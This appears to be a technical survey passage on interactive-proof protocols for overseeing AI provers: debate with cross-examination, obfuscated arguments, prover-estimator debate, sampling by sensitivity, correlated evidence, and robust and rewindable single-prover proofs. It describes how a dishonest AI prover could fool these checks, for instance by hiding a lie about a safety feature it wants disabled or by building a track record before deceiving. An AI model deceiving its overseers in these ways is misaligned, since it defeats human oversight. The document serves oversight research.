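Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who credit Barnes and Christiano with introducing cross-examination in 2020, define it formally as letting both debaters and the verifier question independent copies of either debater. The copies can't communicate. With language models, this can be as simple as asking the same model again without the earlier messages. The precautions against hidden channels between isolated provers apply here too.

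As with isolated provers, honest copies sometimes disagree by accident, so a rule that a debater loses after any contradiction would punish honest debaters. The verifier could instead put each disputed question to five copies and take the majority answer. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. A majority vote won't help if the question is unclear and honest copies are split over how to read it.

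### From PSPACE to NEXP

Like an isolated prover, a copy of the proponent that sees only one question in effect looks up its answer in a fixed table. Nobody has to write the table down, so it can be exponentially large. Allowing the proponent to be cross-examined in effect commits it to the whole table at the start of the debate.

In an ordinary debate, the proponent can commit only to what it has written, which the verifier must be able to read. If the state of a long computation is too large to write out, the proponent can describe it vaguely and fill in the details later to suit the branch under dispute. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask for any single detail and hold the proponent to it.

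This is enough to handle every problem in NEXP. Babai and colleagues used a kind of formula with exponentially many variables and a short rule that produces any clause. The proponent claims that some assignment makes every clause true. If the claim is false, any table the proponent's copies answer from makes at least one clause false. The opponent names that clause. The verifier uses the rule to look it up, asks three separate copies of the proponent for the value of one variable each, and sees that the clause fails.

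In the last section, two isolated provers could pass each round of questions about the eight-clause formula with probability 23/24, because the verifier had to pick a clause at random. Here the opponent names the false clause, so the verifier catches the lie on the first attempt. The proof of MIP = NEXP needed algebra to detect one false clause among exponentially many. An opponent can point that clause out, so the result for opposed provers needs no algebra and holds for every oracle.

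Irving and Marshall compare what different classes require with and without an oracle:

| Problems to settle | Provers required if the proof need not relativise | Provers required if it must relativise |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, which may be malicious | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers that can't communicate, and may be colluding | Two competing provers that can question copies of each other |
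| RE | Two provers that share entangled quantum bits | Two competing provers with pointers into a memory of unlimited size |

RE contains the problems for which a computer can eventually confirm every "yes" answer, however long that takes. A pointer refers to a place in a stored table, so the debaters can discuss an entry without copying everything around it. Irving and Marshall call this last row silly because no real computer has unlimited memory.

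The right-hand column requires a much stronger assumption about the provers. They must compete, and the honest one must play well, whereas all the provers in the left-hand column may be dishonest. For NEXP, playing well can mean finding one false clause among exponentially many, which may take exponential time. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this because it is limited to computations that the honest side can carry out. It uses cross-examination so that the verifier needs to read only the disputed part.

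### When experts disagree

So far, the expert has always given the same answer to the same question. Real people disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also study an oracle that answers randomly, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The proponent gives the probability that a human rater would call a study flawed, say 3/4, rather than stating flatly that it is flawed. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks many raters. The proponent wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

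The review can then continue only if somebody decides whether this study counts as flawed. The proponent shouldn't decide alone, because it could choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to an absurd conclusion. So the debaters draw the outcome jointly. A copy of each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the protocol adds the two and drops any whole part. The result is random if at least one copy picks at random. Cross-examination keeps the second number from depending on the first.

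Many small misstatements can still add up. Suppose an expert would approve each of the 1,024 contracts with probability 99.9%. The chance of approving all of them is then 36%. If the proponent reports 100% for each contract, each report is off by a tenth of a percentage point, but the overall result becomes 100% instead of 36%. To catch this, the verifier would need thousands of opinions on a single contract.

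The theorem therefore includes a measure of sensitivity, K. If changing every probability by at most a small amount δ can change the probability of the final result by at most Kδ, the verifier needs a number of queries proportional to K². The debate then has completeness 3/5 and soundness error 2/5, and repeating it reduces both kinds of error. If K stays fixed, the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, though a tighter proof could probably lower that figure a good deal.

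The protocol saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the audit, K is about 1,024 because the conclusion depends on every contract. K² is over a million, far more than the 1,024 judgements the verifier wanted to avoid. Debate settles the audit with a single question if the expert never wavers, but this theorem gives the verifier no saving if the expert sometimes does.

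## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In the last section, the opponent could name contract 613 because it had judged all 1,024 contracts itself. But a debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. This happens with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument of many steps whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

Barnes and Christiano met this problem in experiments where people debated physics puzzles. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Cross-examination and other rule changes had already dealt with evasive answers and shifting meanings, but a dishonest debater could still split a false answer into many plausible steps. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the bad one. As far as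 Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every puzzle they studied.

The researchers did not systematically show the arguments to other experts, who might have found the flaws. Barnes also expressed doubts later, in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). The honest debaters may have chosen fragile arguments when sturdier ones existed, and the general recipe for obfuscation may not work for every claim. The experiments are good evidence that the problem occurs, but weak evidence of how often it would occur between AI models.

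### An argument with one hidden flaw

Factoring gives the simplest example. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of two primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater makes two claims: no such factor lies in the lower half of that range, and none lies in the upper half.

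Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent has to say which, then do the same for the half it picked, through about a thousand halvings. An opponent that could do this reliably could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who can learn that factors are hard to find and that an opponent's failure to find one therefore means little. Their general recipe is harder to spot. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither side can settle. It then makes two claims:

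1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, only the first claim is false, and if A is true, only the second is. The debater can split each claim again with a new undecided statement, which gives four claims, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the single false one.

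A false audit report with one wrong judgement has the same structure, except that both provers in the audit know where the error is. Here, even the debater who built the argument doesn't know.

### Accept it or reject it

A judge who accepts every argument in which the opponent can't name a false step will accept obfuscated arguments, so soundness fails. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent claims it has an error somewhere, completeness fails, because a dishonest opponent can always make that claim about a long honest argument.

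Checking a few steps hardly helps. If the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 claims at random, an honest argument always passes and an obfuscated one passes 98% of the time. If the argument passes, a judge who was 50% sure it was honest should now be 50.5% sure.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long and fragile. An argument less than half written out already had around 30 statements, and an error in any of a large number of them could invalidate the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 such steps and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 55% sure of the conclusion.

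Doubly-efficient debate escapes the dilemma by making the proponent write out every step so that the opponent can check them all. This isn't always possible. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), the version of a computation that a person could judge may be far too long for an AI model to produce, even when the model's own version is short. Human experts have a similar difficulty. A physicist who has worked on a kind of puzzle for years may see at once that one approach will get messy, but have no short argument that would convince a layperson.

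Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on problems in MA. MA is NP with a verifier that may use randomness, so it covers what a written proof of reasonable length can establish. The theorems that extend debate to PSPACE and NEXP assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw.

### Estimating instead of refuting

A software developer who reviews a huge, tangled function may be sure that it contains bugs without being able to point to one. The sensible response is to assign a low probability to the function working. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) builds a protocol around this response. The prover's opponent, called the estimator, only has to give probabilities instead of naming the false step, and the prover has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

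The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question. The estimator gives a probability that the true answer is "yes". A trusted random draw turns this probability into a "yes" or "no", and the prover earns a small reward if the result matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
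3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim, taking into account how the sub-claims depend on each other. Random draws with these probabilities make each sub-claim true or false.
4. A rule agreed beforehand, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", turns the drawn results into a 1 or a 0 for the current claim. If the prover said "too low", it earns this value minus the estimate. If it said "too high", it earns the estimate minus this value. "About right" earns nothing.
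5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with that sub-claim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, the human judge's answer takes the place of the random draws.

Whatever the prover earns, the estimator loses, and vice versa. The stakes rise by a fixed factor in each round. With three levels of sub-claims and a factor of 4, the opening reward is 1/256, the next three rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final comparison with the judge's answer has a stake of 1.

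Suppose an obfuscated argument has one level of 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the main claim to be true. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 99%. If it treated the sub-claims as independent, all 100 would be true in 37% of draws, which contradicts its 0%, and the prover could profit by saying "too low". The estimator therefore makes them dependent by specifying that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. The main claim is then false in every draw.

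The prover can still challenge one of the 99% estimates as too low or too high. A "too low" challenge is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but it loses 0.99 the other time, so its average gain is zero. A "too high" challenge also averages zero, so the estimator has neutralised the false argument without finding the flaw.

This works only because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either. A prover that planted the error could pick that sub-claim, say "too high", and earn 0.99 by exposing its own error. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that the two debaters must therefore have similar knowledge, for instance by being the same model.

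For soundness in general, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover strategy, some estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, on average over the questions. A prover that answers wrongly then earns next to nothing. The estimator may consult the prover's strategy, and it needs more computing power than the prover by a factor that grows as 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per step. With ten sub-claims, 2²ᑫ is already about a million, so the two have "comparable" computing power only when q is very small.

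The proof builds the estimator by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute, so the theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists but not how training would find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the institute's research agenda, lists a faster construction as an open problem, though the institute suspects that exponential time is unavoidable without further assumptions.

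### Which honest arguments can win

An honest prover must be able to answer every sub-claim it introduces, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the sub-claims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If every sub-claim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability may be off by at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ.

The stakes grow by the same factor ρ. Suppose the estimator gives a false probability for the main claim. In the next round, it must either contradict its first estimate, which costs it money at once, or be wrong about some sub-claim by at least 1/ρ as much. The stake on that sub-claim is ρ times higher, so the estimator can't reduce its loss by spreading the error over many sub-claims. At the bottom level, the judge's answer determines the payout. An honest prover with a stable argument of d levels therefore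 earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, or 1/256 in the example with three levels, whatever the estimator does.

If a conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims and all of them are true, a dishonest estimator can still give the same figures as before, 0% for the conclusion and 99% for each sub-claim. The honest prover picks any sub-claim, says "too low", and earns 0.01. The prover with the obfuscated argument averaged zero. Telling the two apart would take roughly a hundred debates, which is about as much work for the judge as checking every sub-claim.

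In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that the dilemma remains and the protocol resolves it in favour of soundness. Barnes argued that obfuscated arguments were always a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case for debate, replied that most people who knew of the problem had probably not seen it that way, so the result should change their minds considerably.

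Both can be right. Removing the incentive to lie, even when nobody can find the lie, is a real gain. The protocol's usefulness depends on how many true conclusions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

### Catching a lie by sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. It replaces probabilities and bets with samples that the second debater draws from the prover's answers.

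One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the prover states that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that description, so the prover has lied about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4. Four independent checks bring the chance of missing every lie below one third.

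If the prover states that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one lie is enough to reverse the majority. Checking one of those 50 papers at random finds the lie with probability 1/50, and only checking all 50 is certain to find it. Li and colleagues let the second debater object that such an argument is too sensitive, and the prover then loses.

To measure sensitivity, they use a quantity from the study of yes/no functions. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if reversing the prover's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give every sensitive set B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For each single sub-claim, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity ρ is the largest total weight possible under this limit:

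ρ = max Σ w(B), where Σ w(B) over all sets B containing i is at most 1, for every sub-claim i.

The formula describes a game between a liar and a checker. The liar chooses a sensitive set at random and lies about everything in it, and the checker chooses one sub-claim at random. If both use the best possible probabilities, the checker finds a lie with probability exactly 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this is the same ρ as in their stability condition.

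| The prover's statement | ρ | Chance that one check finds a lie | Chance that 20 independent checks all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are needed | 3.9 | at least 26% | at most 0.3% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are needed | 50 | at least 2% | at most 67% |
| All 1,024 contracts permit the sale, and all are needed | 1,024 | at least 0.1% | at most 98% |

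The full protocol repeats the check over several levels, because a question like "is this paper correct?" may itself need an argument. At each level:

1. The prover splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. Its answers must imply the current claim under the agreed rule, or it loses.
2. The second debater calculates ρ for these answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, the prover loses.
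3. The second debater picks a sub-claim at random, using the checker's best odds, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.

At the bottom, the human judge answers the remaining question, and the prover wins if its answer agrees.

If the main claim is false, each random pick lands on another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels, the debate ends on a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed to catch the false claim is roughly proportional to ρᵈ. With q = 99, ρ = 4 and d = 3, ρᵈ is 64, whereas the complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. Seventy debates, with one human judgement each, bring the soundness error below one third. The prover must answer 297 sub-claims in each debate.

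The second debater only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the prover's answers and then pick among them at random. It doesn't need to know whether any of them are right. For a simple rule such as majority, a trusted computer program could do this. Much of the protection therefore comes from the structure of the argument, and little from having an opponent.

### A guarantee for each question

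The two protocols cover the same class of arguments but give different guarantees. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. To approximate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover.

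Li and colleagues' protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does. A prover with a true claim and a suitable argument always wins. Against a false claim, the second debater follows the same sampling rule whether the prover is clever, careless or hostile. Li and colleagues expect training towards such a strategy to be more stable.

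Their guarantee also holds in the worst case, because the bound of 1/ρᵈ applies to each false claim separately, as the definition of soundness requires. The older guarantee is an average over a collection of questions. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns a safety feature that the prover would like to disable. Lying about this question alone barely changes the prover's average reward, so a training process that has almost reached equilibrium may leave the lie in place. Random sampling catches this lie as often as it catches any other.

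No protocol in this framework can do much better. Li and colleagues prove that if an argument has sensitivity at least ρ at each of its d levels, and its final questions are all different, then any method with an error probability of at most e must make at least

(1 − 2e)ρᵈ

queries to human judgement. With ρᵈ = 64 and an error of one third, that is 22 queries, compared with the protocol's 70.

The proof uses the same kind of deception as the proof about a single prover and parity. It starts with a true claim and finds a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if flipped, but that the method is unlikely to check. When those answers are flipped, the method usually fails to detect the change.

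The bound counts the second debater's queries as well as the judge's, and it treats human judgement as a black box that gives answers only on request. The bound doesn't apply to an opponent that has learned how people judge and can predict those answers, which is how ordinary debate settles the audit with one query. But that opponent must still do the work of predicting the answers, even if it has to predict 970,299 of them to find a false one.

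### Why the audit gains nothing

The audit report depends on all 1,024 of its judgements, so its sensitivity is 1,024, the highest possible. If the verifier limits sensitivity to 4, an honest prover with a correct report loses at once. If the verifier raises the limit to 1,024, each debate finds a single bad contract with probability 1/1,024, so 20 debates find it just under 2% of the time, which is no better than opening 20 contracts at random.

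Arranging the contracts differently doesn't help. A tree that splits them in two at each of ten levels has ρ = 2 at every level, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two levels of 32 also give 32² = 1,024. The verifier would need 1,125 debates to reduce the soundness error to one third. This is more than the number of contracts because independent random picks sometimes repeat.

A two-level argument in which each claim rests on 99 sub-claims and ρ is 4 has 9,801 questions at the bottom, over nine times as many as the audit. Yet 20 debates catch a false claim 72% of the time. The verifier's budget is large enough for this larger argument because a single error can't decide the outcome.

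Asking an easier question would make the audit less sensitive to any one contract, but the answer wouldn't help a buyer who can lose the deal over just one. Suppose the buyer asks whether at least 900 of the 1,024 contracts permit the sale. If the prover says that all of them do and the true number is below 900, at least 125 answers are lies, and 20 checks miss them all only 7% of the time.

Most real arguments probably have at least one such weak point. UK AISI gives the example of restating a problem in more detail before gathering evidence on it. If the restatement is wrong, gathering more evidence won't make the conclusion sound.

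### Evidence that fails together

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a way to make a fragile argument stable. Wherever the argument relies on a single human judgement, the prover instead supplies many separate pieces of evidence, and the protocol takes a majority vote. They require each piece to point to the right answer with high probability, whatever the other pieces show, so that a few mistakes don't change the result.

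The debate can't check that the pieces of evidence are independent. Normally, an unstable argument only makes an honest prover lose. But when a vote replaces the original judgement, the debate settles how the vote comes out, and the vote can be wrong if the pieces share a mistake. The verifier may then accept a false claim even though both sides followed every rule, so soundness also depends on independence.

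Even a weak correlation does a lot of damage. The earlier formula for a panel of judges applies to these votes too. If each of n votes is wrong with probability e, and any two errors have correlation r, the share of wrong votes has variance

e(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With m independent votes, the variance would be e(1 − e)/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This m is the effective number of votes. At r = 0.01, a hundred votes are equivalent to 50 independent ones, a thousand to 91, and ten thousand to 99. m never exceeds 1/r, which is 100 here, however many votes the prover adds.

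An effective number of 100 independent votes describes only the variance. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least half of 100 independent votes are wrong is below one in 10²². With a correlation of 0.01, that chance can be as high as one in 180, even with an unlimited number of votes. It is this high if the votes are usually a little more than 90% reliable, but half of them are wrong together on about one question in 180.

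This worst case follows from an inequality that *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) applies to the protocol. The forum post notes that no specialist has checked it, but the calculation is standard. The post's simplest example is a blind spot shared by all the evidence. With probability e every vote is wrong, and otherwise every vote is right. Each piece of evidence on its own looks exactly as reliable as independent evidence would, but the majority is wrong with probability e however many votes there are.

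Suppose that all 66 supporting papers in the earlier example used the same faulty data set. Sampling works extremely well if the judge can recognise the fault, because checking any one paper reveals it. Otherwise, every paper passes, and the majority is no better evidence than a single paper. Human judges are prone to this kind of failure because, as UK AISI notes, their biases are highly correlated across judges.

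The forum post proposes estimating the correlation from past debates and not relying on a vote when the worst-case estimate is too high. This requires past questions whose answers have since become known. A deceptive prover could also keep its evidence independent until it had a good record.

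## Protocols that need no honest prover

Debate settles the original audit with one question to the expert, but only if the opponent can find the bad contract and wants to expose it. Chen and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic. A developer would have to give both models the right incentives, make sure they are equally capable, and rely on one of them to tell the truth. That reliance makes sense only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which may be true of only some tasks. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when people don't know whether they can trust any model.

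Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover and don't assume it is honest. Barbara and colleagues had ruled out such protocols for computations in general, so the new ones cover only computations whose output can't be changed by a few wrong answers.

### Conclusions that tolerate wrong answers

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The original audit is barely robust, because changing one of its 1,024 judgements reverses the conclusion.

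Suppose instead that the buyer only wants to know whether at least half of the contracts permit the sale, and that the true share is either below 30% or above 70%. A report can then reach the wrong conclusion only if more than 20% of its judgements (at least 205) are wrong, so ε is 0.2. The verifier checks 20 contracts at random and accepts if the report is right about all of them. Each check of such a report finds a correct judgement with probability at most 0.8, so the verifier accepts it with probability at most 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, compared with 98% in the original audit.

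In general, the probability that t checks all miss is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is less than e^(−εt). The verifier therefore needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, however many answers the computation uses. With the same robustness, 20 checks would work equally well for a million contracts. In the last section's terms, the fractional block sensitivity of such a conclusion is below 1/ε.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the oracle stands for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse wouldn't mean much. Chen and colleagues also suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

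Redundancy of this kind protects against occasional mistakes, because random mistakes rarely concentrate on one contract. It wouldn't make the original audit robust, though, because a dishonest prover can put all its lies on the same contract. Suppose 11 experts judge each of the 1,024 contracts and the majority decides. Reversing the conclusion then takes six false answers about one contract. Those six are about 0.05% of the 11,264 answers, or roughly half the fraction needed in the original audit, where one lie among 1,024 answers was enough.

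Debate sometimes has a similar restriction, since the safety case by Buhl and colleagues also relies on a protocol that needs stable arguments. Debate's advantage on fragile conclusions is therefore greatest when the opponent can find the error.

### Proving the rest of the computation

The verifier hardly needs a prover to find a simple majority. If 30% of the contracts permit the sale, a verifier that checks 20 at random and goes with the majority, tossing a coin to settle ties, is wrong only about 3% of the time. A prover becomes useful when a long calculation follows the judgements. Suppose the judgements feed into a financial model that takes millions of steps to decide whether the company is worth its price, and that the result would be the same even if 20% of the judgements were wrong. The verifier then has to check both the judgements and the calculation.

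If the computation's questions to the oracle don't depend on earlier answers, the protocol by Chen and colleagues works roughly as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to the oracle together with its answer.
2. It proves that the claimed output follows from the recorded answers. These answers take the oracle's place in the calculation, so the techniques that failed for human judgement work again.
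3. The verifier picks a number of entries proportional to 1/ε, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs from the recorded one.
5. The prover proves that these are the questions the computation really asks. Without this step, it could replace a question about a bad contract with one about a good contract and answer truthfully.

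If the claimed output is false, the prover has two options. It can record mostly correct answers, but then the output doesn't follow from them and the proof in step 2 fails. Or it can record enough wrong answers to produce the output, but robustness means these make up more than a fraction ε of the list, so the verifier will probably find one in step 4.

The list may be far too long for the verifier to read, so the protocol must stop the prover from inventing entries when the verifier asks for them. Its first version uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input and rejects if the input differs in many places from every valid one. Here the input is the list of true answers, which the expert's judgement fixes in advance. If the claim is false, this list differs in many places from every list that would support the claim. Steps 4 and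 5 force the prover to reveal entries from the true list, so the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability.

A second version uses cryptography. The prover first sends a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the whole list. No efficient algorithm can find a second list with the same fingerprint. The prover then proves that some list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output, and reveals the entries that the verifier picks. The published protocol checks 2/ε entries, and the chance that none of them is a lie is at most e⁻², or about 14%. For ε = 0.2, it checks ten entries.

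The cryptographic version needs only a constant number of rounds, but it is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to base oversight on unproven assumptions, because AI is putting these assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that challenge the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula has a solution. If those results hold, another new algorithm gives a faster attack on the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

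Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that follow a polynomial of low degree. The computation needn't be robust, and the verifier asks the oracle only one question, but the question must be at a random number, the step that made sum-check fail in the audit. A trusted party could calculate the missing values for a database by reading every entry, but for an expert it would have to ask for every judgement.

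### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In real investigations, people rarely choose all their questions in advance. They might first ask whether a contract needs the supplier's consent and, if it does, whether a letter on file gives that consent. An early lie can then change every question that follows.

The definition of robustness allows for this by counting only the lies themselves. A later answer counts as correct if it correctly answers the question asked, even if an earlier lie led to that question. This makes robustness harder to achieve. If the first answer decides which of two files the rest of the audit covers, one lie there can result in thousands of truthful answers about the wrong file.

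The proof is also harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. The verifier would need all the first-level answers to confirm that the second-level questions are correct. A proximity proof guarantees only that some list close to the true first-level answers leads to those questions. Many lists are that close, so the prover could choose among them after learning which second-level entries the verifier wants to see, and the verifier would have no single second-level list to check.

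To prevent this, the prover sends a checksum for each level at the start. A checksum is a string calculated from the list. Here, no two lists close to the true one may have the same checksum, so at most one of them matches the checksum the prover sent.

Eleven bits are enough to distinguish any two different lists of 1,024 yes/no answers that each have at most one wrong answer. Each contract gets an eleven-digit binary number, starting from 1. For each digit position, the prover reports whether the number of "yes" contracts with a 1 in that position is odd or even. Two such lists disagree about either one or two contracts. If they disagree about one, its number contains at least one 1, and the reports for that position differ. If they disagree about two, the reports differ in any position where the two contracts' numbers differ, and there is at least one.

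Tolerating more wrong answers requires a longer checksum. Chen and colleagues build theirs from Reed–Solomon codes, a standard tool for correcting errors in stored data. The modified audit tolerates 204 wrong answers, so its checksum would take about 4,000 bits, which saves nothing over sending all 1,024 answers. The checksum reduces the verifier's reading only when the tolerated fraction of wrong answers is small. A verifier can shorten the checksum by assuming less robustness than the computation has, but must then ask the oracle more questions.

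With the checksums in place, the parties run one proximity proof for each level, from the last to the first. They finish with an ordinary interactive proof, because the first-level questions depend only on the input. With d levels, the number of questions to the oracle is roughly proportional to d/ε.

### Restoring a saved state

Guan and colleagues avoid both the checksums and the cryptography by giving the verifier a power it lacks in classical proof systems. A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can save the model's state and restore it later. In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier can do this at any point, and the restored model retains nothing from after the save.

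A verifier that can save and restore the prover's state can read parts of a long list without receiving the rest. The prover computes the list and keeps it. The verifier saves the prover's state, asks for entry 7, restores the state and asks for entry 613. Each answer can depend only on the saved state and one question, so the prover can't adapt the list to the questions. The saved state must include any random numbers that the prover uses.

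In the clause-variable game with the eight-clause formula, a single prover who remembers the questions passes every round. If the verifier restores the prover to its earlier state before asking for each of a clause's three variables, the answers come from one fixed assignment, which makes one of the eight clauses false. The verifier then catches the lie in one round out of eight, compared with one in 24 for two isolated provers, and needs 35 rounds instead of 109 to bring the soundness error below 1%.

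Rewindable proofs and multi-prover proofs can establish the same claims, and Guan and colleagues prove this in both directions:

- A verifier can turn any multi-prover proof into a rewindable one by holding each prover's conversation separately with the same model, restoring it in between. The soundness error stays the same.
- Two isolated provers can replace a rewindable one if the verifier repeats one of its questions to the second prover, with the loss of soundness given earlier for that method.

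With 100 questions and an error of one third, the second conversion raises the error bound to 99.3%. The verifier then has to repeat the protocol 165 times to bring it back to one third.

The main theorem concerns a circuit with n input bits, m output bits and S gates, some of which put short questions to the oracle. If the circuit is ε-robust on the given input, there is a rewindable proof of its output in which, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

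- an honest prover always convinces the verifier, and the soundness error is at most 1/3, even against a prover with unlimited computing power;
- the verifier spends time n + m + S preparing the circuit once, and then n + m + 1/ε on each input;
- the verifier asks the oracle 1/ε questions;
- the honest prover's time is n + m + S + 1/ε, so it grows linearly with the size of the computation.

The prover stores its record of the computation in an error-correcting code, which turns any two different records into strings that differ in many places. The verifier can therefore detect an invalid record by reading a few symbols. A dishonest prover can succeed in three ways. It can get an invalid record past these tests or give a false reading of a valid one, each with probability at most 1/12, or the verifier may sample only correct answers, which has probability at most 1/6 with (ln 6)/ε samples.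 The total is at most 1/3. The modified audit therefore needs nine checks.

The verifier can reduce the error further by restoring the prover to its initial state and running the protocol again with fresh random choices. Four runs bring the error to just over 1%.

The table compares this protocol with the earlier ones, again omitting constant and logarithmic factors. ℓ is the number of oracle answers in the computation, and D is its depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence.

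| Protocol | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, questions fixed in advance | every prover | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Chen and colleagues, d levels of questions | every prover | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Chen and colleagues, with hashes | provers that run in polynomial time | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Guan and colleagues, with rewinding | every prover that the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preparation |

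Rewinding doesn't help with the original audit, because restoring a prover that lies consistently about contract 613 won't reveal the lie.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues measured the resources the protocol uses on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier, built like the judge in a debate experiment by Irving and colleagues, that guesses a digit from six of an image's nonzero pixels. It guesses right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels are chosen at random. The computation collected many such guesses about one image and output whether more than half named a particular digit. Each guess used one oracle gate, and the circuits had between 256 (2⁸) and about 67 million (2²⁶) of these gates.

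The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. A robustness of 0.31 means that about 81% of the guesses name the right digit, so 31% would have to change before it lost its majority. The verifier sampled the smallest number of answers t for which

(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ 2⁻⁴¹.

This leaves room for the protocol's other errors within a total soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Taking logarithms gives t ≥ 28.4/0.371 = 76.6 for a robustness of ε = 0.31, so the verifier needs 77 queries. A robustness of 0.32 gives 74 queries, and 0.30 gives 80. The formula doesn't depend on circuit size, and the measured medians stayed between 74 and 80 throughout.

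| Oracle gates | Verifier's queries | Verifier's time, as a multiple of running the circuit | Prover's time, as a multiple of running the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

At the largest size, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer queries than the circuit and took about an eighth of the time. Each query was a fast table lookup because the researchers had computed all the guesses beforehand, so the verifier became faster than running the circuit only at about seven million gates. With a slow oracle, such as a person, the running time would depend mostly on the number of queries, and the verifier would save time even on the smallest circuit, where it made 76 queries instead of 256.

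The images favoured the protocol, because Guan and colleagues used the first 50 for which the smallest circuit accepted the right digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8. If only 59.4% of the guesses about an image were right, its robustness would be about 0.09, and the verifier would need almost 290 queries. The reported runs used honest provers, so the soundness error comes from the proof rather than from tests with cheating provers.

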